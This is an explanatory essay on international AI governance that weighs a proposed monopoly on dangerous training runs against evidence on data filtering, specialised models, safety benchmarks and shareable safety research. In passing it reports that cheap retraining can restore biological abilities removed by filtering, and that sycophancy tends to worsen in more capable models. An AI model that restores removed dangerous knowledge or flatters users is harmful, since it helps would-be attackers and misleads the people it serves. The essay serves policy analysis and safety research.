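In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a January 2026 Forethought note, MacAskill proposes giving an international project a monopoly on only some large training runs. These runs would exceed a compute limit and aim for AI that could substantially automate AI research or chip design, or that could produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could train large models for other purposes.

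He worries most about AI research because, once AI could do all of it, a small lead could quickly become a decisive one and governments would have little time to respond.

MacAskill describes two ways to enforce the monopoly. In the first, which his draft treaty uses, companies would need the project's approval for every training run above the limit, and only trusted developers that accepted oversight would get it. In the second, governments would outlaw the dangerous models but let companies train models without approval. This would restrict companies less, but inspectors might discover a violation only after a company had trained the model.

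The project would also encourage what MacAskill calls "artificial wisdom". He wants AI that forecasts events, analyses policies, helps people reason about ethics, finds agreements that benefit both sides and quickly teaches officials about new developments. Governments could fund these systems with grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy one that met a set standard. The project could also build some of them itself.

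This plan should be easier for companies to accept than a general ban. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race, because they could still buy advanced AI. Some helpful systems would benefit a country even if its rival had them. For example, the United States would benefit if China had an AI that was good at finding treaties both countries preferred.

MacAskill says the note is unfinished and that he doesn't plan to pursue it. He acknowledges that a rule might miss some dangerous capabilities and that outsiders might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one.

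### Can a rule pick out the dangerous abilities?

A reader commenting on the Forethought note doubted that anyone could clearly define AI that does AI research. MacAskill answered that governments outlaw financial fraud even though they can't list every form it takes. Only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs, so the project could audit their models during training and place its own supervisors on their staff.

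The comparison with fraud is only partly reassuring. Courts judge fraud after it has happened, but a model that can automate AI research may do harm before a court rules on it. Inspectors would therefore have to measure its abilities early.

Companies and regulators already use thresholds to identify potentially dangerous models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Regulators have used training compute as a rough substitute for capability. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup>. These rules show that governments can agree on a compute threshold, but compute is a poor measure of what a model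 can do.

A rule based on the developer's aim would probably fail, because a company could sincerely intend to train a better programming assistant and still produce a model that is better at AI research. The project would therefore have to test how much each new model sped up AI research and set a limit on that speedup.

Progress in this ability has been gradual enough for auditors to follow. But the limit would be expensive for companies, because programming is one of the main things customers pay for. Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that they work best when the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority makes the decisions. Large training runs need such facilities, but a great many people want the resulting models.

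### Turning a permitted model into a forbidden one

Changing a finished model takes far less equipment than training one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could make such changes harder by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the method, a small AI model then checked them so that harmless biology could stay in.

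The filtered models did much worse on a test of knowledge related to biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The models also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models protected by earlier methods. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

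*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of exploiting this weakness in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected their other work, with larger differences in larger models. Retraining on the missing data restored the lost ability for at most about $80 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data and the skill to use it could also undo the safeguard in O'Brien's language models for less than $100. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise concludes that filtering may not keep harmful abilities out of open biology models.

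So filtering protects well against carelessness but poorly against a determined expert. The problem is much less serious when a company keeps the weights and customers use the model remotely, since the company controls who can retrain it. MacAskill's plan would probably require permitted models near the limit to stay closed, which conflicts with the open release that many supporters of public AI want.

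Filtering would also be much harder to apply to AI research. A biology filter can remove a small part of the training data, but AI research depends on programming, mathematics and general reasoning. A model without those skills would be of little use for forecasting or policy advice.

### Do doctors, teachers and banks need general models?

If specialised models could provide the public benefits of AI, governments could restrict general models without losing much of that benefit. The most evidence on this comes from medicine, and it is mixed. MedGemma, a medical model that Google built from its general Gemma models, averaged 78.5% across the tasks in *PsychiatryBench* (2025). Two much larger general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored 80.2% and 80.4%. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. But on open-ended work such as planning a patient's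 care, it scored 81.7%, considerably below the best general models.

Other tests show a similar division. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests whether AI can critically assess biomedical articles, found that general models often matched or beat their medical versions. In medical imaging, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often outperformed general ones on the kinds of image they were built for but did poorly on rarer kinds. The paper suggests that large general models may be the better foundation for complex clinical work.

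There is less direct evidence for education and finance. Spotting laundered money in payment records is a narrow task that a specialised system can do. A tutor has to follow a confused pupil's explanation and respond to it, which is why most of the tutoring trials described earlier used general language models. Forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation are even more open-ended, so the abilities MacAskill most wants to encourage are among those most likely to need a general model.

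But a general model doesn't have to be a frontier model. Newer models have long since surpassed the chatbot that Nigerian pupils learned from in the World Bank's trial. An applied body could do a great deal with models a year or two old, which would remain available under a limit on new training runs.

Specialised models can also be dangerous. Protein models help researchers develop medicines but could also help someone design a pathogen, and developers usually publish the models' weights. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained had 3 billion weights and learned from about 315 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, is about 176,000 times higher. His selective monopoly covers only training runs above its limit, so it would need a separate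 rule for biological models, based on their training data and abilities.

### Paying for the helpful kind

An advance purchase commitment works best when people can agree on what counts as success. Suppose governments promised to spend $500 million on the first AI system to beat a panel of experts on 1,000 questions about the coming year. Developers would know the reward before they invested, and the governments would pay nothing if no system succeeded. Nobody has a comparable test of good ethical advice, so grants to several competing groups would be a better way to fund work on it.

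The forecasting prize could also backfire. A company might win it simply by training a more capable general model, in which case governments would have paid to advance the frontier. To reward better forecasting methods more than larger models, governments could limit the compute contestants use, or pay only for improvement over existing models trained with the same amount of compute.

One argument is for speeding up science in general instead of choosing between technologies. In the model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organisations use the newest technology for protection, while small groups that might attack have only older technology. If technology improves by a fraction g each year and attackers are T years behind, the defenders' technology is (1 + g)<sup>T</sup> times as advanced as the attackers'. With a 20-year gap, it is 2.7 times as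 advanced at 5% annual growth and 6.7 times at 10%. Faster science therefore helps defenders in this model, even though it also speeds up dangerous inventions.

AI could weaken this argument by giving small groups abilities that only large organisations used to have. If it gave attackers a fraction x of the technology they lacked, the defenders' advantage would fall to

1 / [(1 − x) / (1 + g)<sup>T</sup> + x]

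With x at one half, the advantage is about 1.5 at 5% growth and 1.7 at 10%. Doubling the growth rate improves the defenders' position by only 20%, compared with about 150% before. The model also assumes that a more advanced defence can stop an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about this, because defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, but it accepts that faster defensive research could avoid some risks.

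### The history of training from human feedback

A safety-only body wouldn't try to build stronger models, so it would avoid having to choose between models. Its research could still make other developers' models stronger. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated it in 2017 as a way to give AI goals that people find hard to write down.

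RLHF for a language model begins with people choosing the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. Later that year OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

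*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives RLHF as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance. RLHF probably added little to GPT-3's knowledge, but it made language models much more useful, which helped attract the money that paid for larger ones. Companies had strong reasons to want models that followed instructions, so they would surely have found a similar method without safety researchers. The safety work may have led them to it sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

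Safety research can speed up AI even if it leaves a model's abilities unchanged. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that developers can't make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research or sell them widely, so alignment difficulties may hold back progress. Solving them would remove that obstacle. Gan's race model shows a similar risk, with companies responding to better safety research by racing harder.

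### What safety tests measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety scores follow general ability. They tested 26 chat models on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and combined each model's results into one capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety test and their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that they are exactly reversed. In every row of the table, a higher test score means a safer model.

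| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Resisting tricks that people wrote to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
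| Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. Even within one subject, the correlation depended on the choice of measure. Ren and colleagues used two measures of whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. One had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the other 0.20.

These results show that more capable models get better scores on many safety tests. They don't show that safety research makes models more capable, so we can infer less from them about a safety-only body than it may seem. They are mainly useful for deciding what to fund. Companies will probably improve a model's knowledge of ethics by making it more capable, but flattery and dangerous knowledge tended to get worse in more capable models, so a public body would add more by working on those problems.

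Newer work weakens the case for treating "safety" as one quantity. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on safety tests for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. The median correlation between different tests was only 0.22, so a model that did well on one often did poorly on another. Two of the tests appeared to trade off against each other in a small group of models, but not in the full group. A safety body could therefore easily misjudge its work if it relied on a single score.

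Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more optimistic. It reports that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules, but that this improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. The graphs illustrate the writer's impressions, not measured data.

### What rival states could study together

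An international safety body that included both the United States and China would have to consider who gained from its research. Bucknall and colleagues examined whether cooperation in four areas of technical safety work could advance frontier capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets or give someone a chance to sabotage a shared system.

They thought verification was one of the easier areas, including methods for confirming how much compute a developer used or whether it trained a model on a particular dataset. Most of these methods wouldn't improve AI because they only check developers' existing claims. Inspectors could still learn secrets about a data centre's equipment, and a country could hide a flaw that let it cheat. Developing the methods openly and rewarding people who find flaws would make such a flaw harder to hide. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar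 problem by letting countries photograph each other's territory only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

Shared safety procedures were also relatively easy to cooperate on, because they mostly contain what all sides already know. For example, countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to protect model weights, without having to describe their own defences.

Testing models for dangerous abilities is harder to do without advancing AI capabilities, because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the methods they discover can be useful to everyone. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" clearly improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some of their systems. Joint tests for false or biased answers would reveal much less about how to improve performance.

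Bucknall and colleagues also put shared infrastructure in the harder group. They accept that a joint computing cluster could help with safety research, but the same chips could train dangerous models. Shared infrastructure, the part of a CERN for AI that most resembles CERN, is therefore among the harder parts for rivals to share. These are expert judgements about risk, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't compare how useful the four areas would be.

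### Which safety research can stand apart

Some training methods also appear to improve safety with little effect on capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding artificial documents to a model's early training data to make it better aligned. The method needs no new algorithm or model design and seems to affect general abilities only marginally. Researchers call any ability lost to a safety method a "safety tax", and companies are more likely to adopt methods when this tax is low.

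The table sorts the main research programmes by how well a safety-only body could keep them apart from capability research.

| Research programme | Separable? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying compute and training data | Mostly | Expert judgement by Bucknall and colleagues |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from training data | Yes, so far | Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, on fairly small models |
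| Aligning models through early training data | Probably | Small effect on ability in *Alignment Pretraining* |
| Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | Probably, though safer models are easier to sell | Negative correlations found by Ren and colleagues |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Partly | Testing methods that later improved models |
| Understanding models' inner workings | Unclear | Ren and colleagues didn't measure it, and it could help developers fix weak models |
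| Supervising AI more capable than its supervisors | Not on current tests | Correlations of 0.78 and 0.89 with capability |
| Training models to give answers people prefer | No | The history of RLHF |

A safety body could get better evidence by testing each new method before publishing it. Its researchers would train the same model with and without the method, using equal compute, and compare the two versions' safety and general ability. That would measure the method's own effect, which correlations between different companies' models can't. The body could then publish methods with little effect on capability and discuss the others with its members first.

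Even cleanly separable research needs time, and someone with the authority to act on its results, to be useful. *Against Racing to AGI* points out that tests for dangerous abilities achieve much less if developers can't hold back a model that fails. Racing also gives safety researchers less time with each model, half as long if companies replace their models twice as quickly.

Automated research is the hardest case, because safety researchers may come to depend on the ability that MacAskill wants to restrict. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that worked on ten known alignment failures, with 28 human researchers for comparison. Public tests or automated audits could measure success on all ten, so the results may not carry over to more open-ended problems. Still, an AI that can invent and test better ways to align a model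 can probably also find ways to make it more capable. A selective ban would need an exception for safety work, and anyone granted it would have one of the most useful tools for advancing the frontier.
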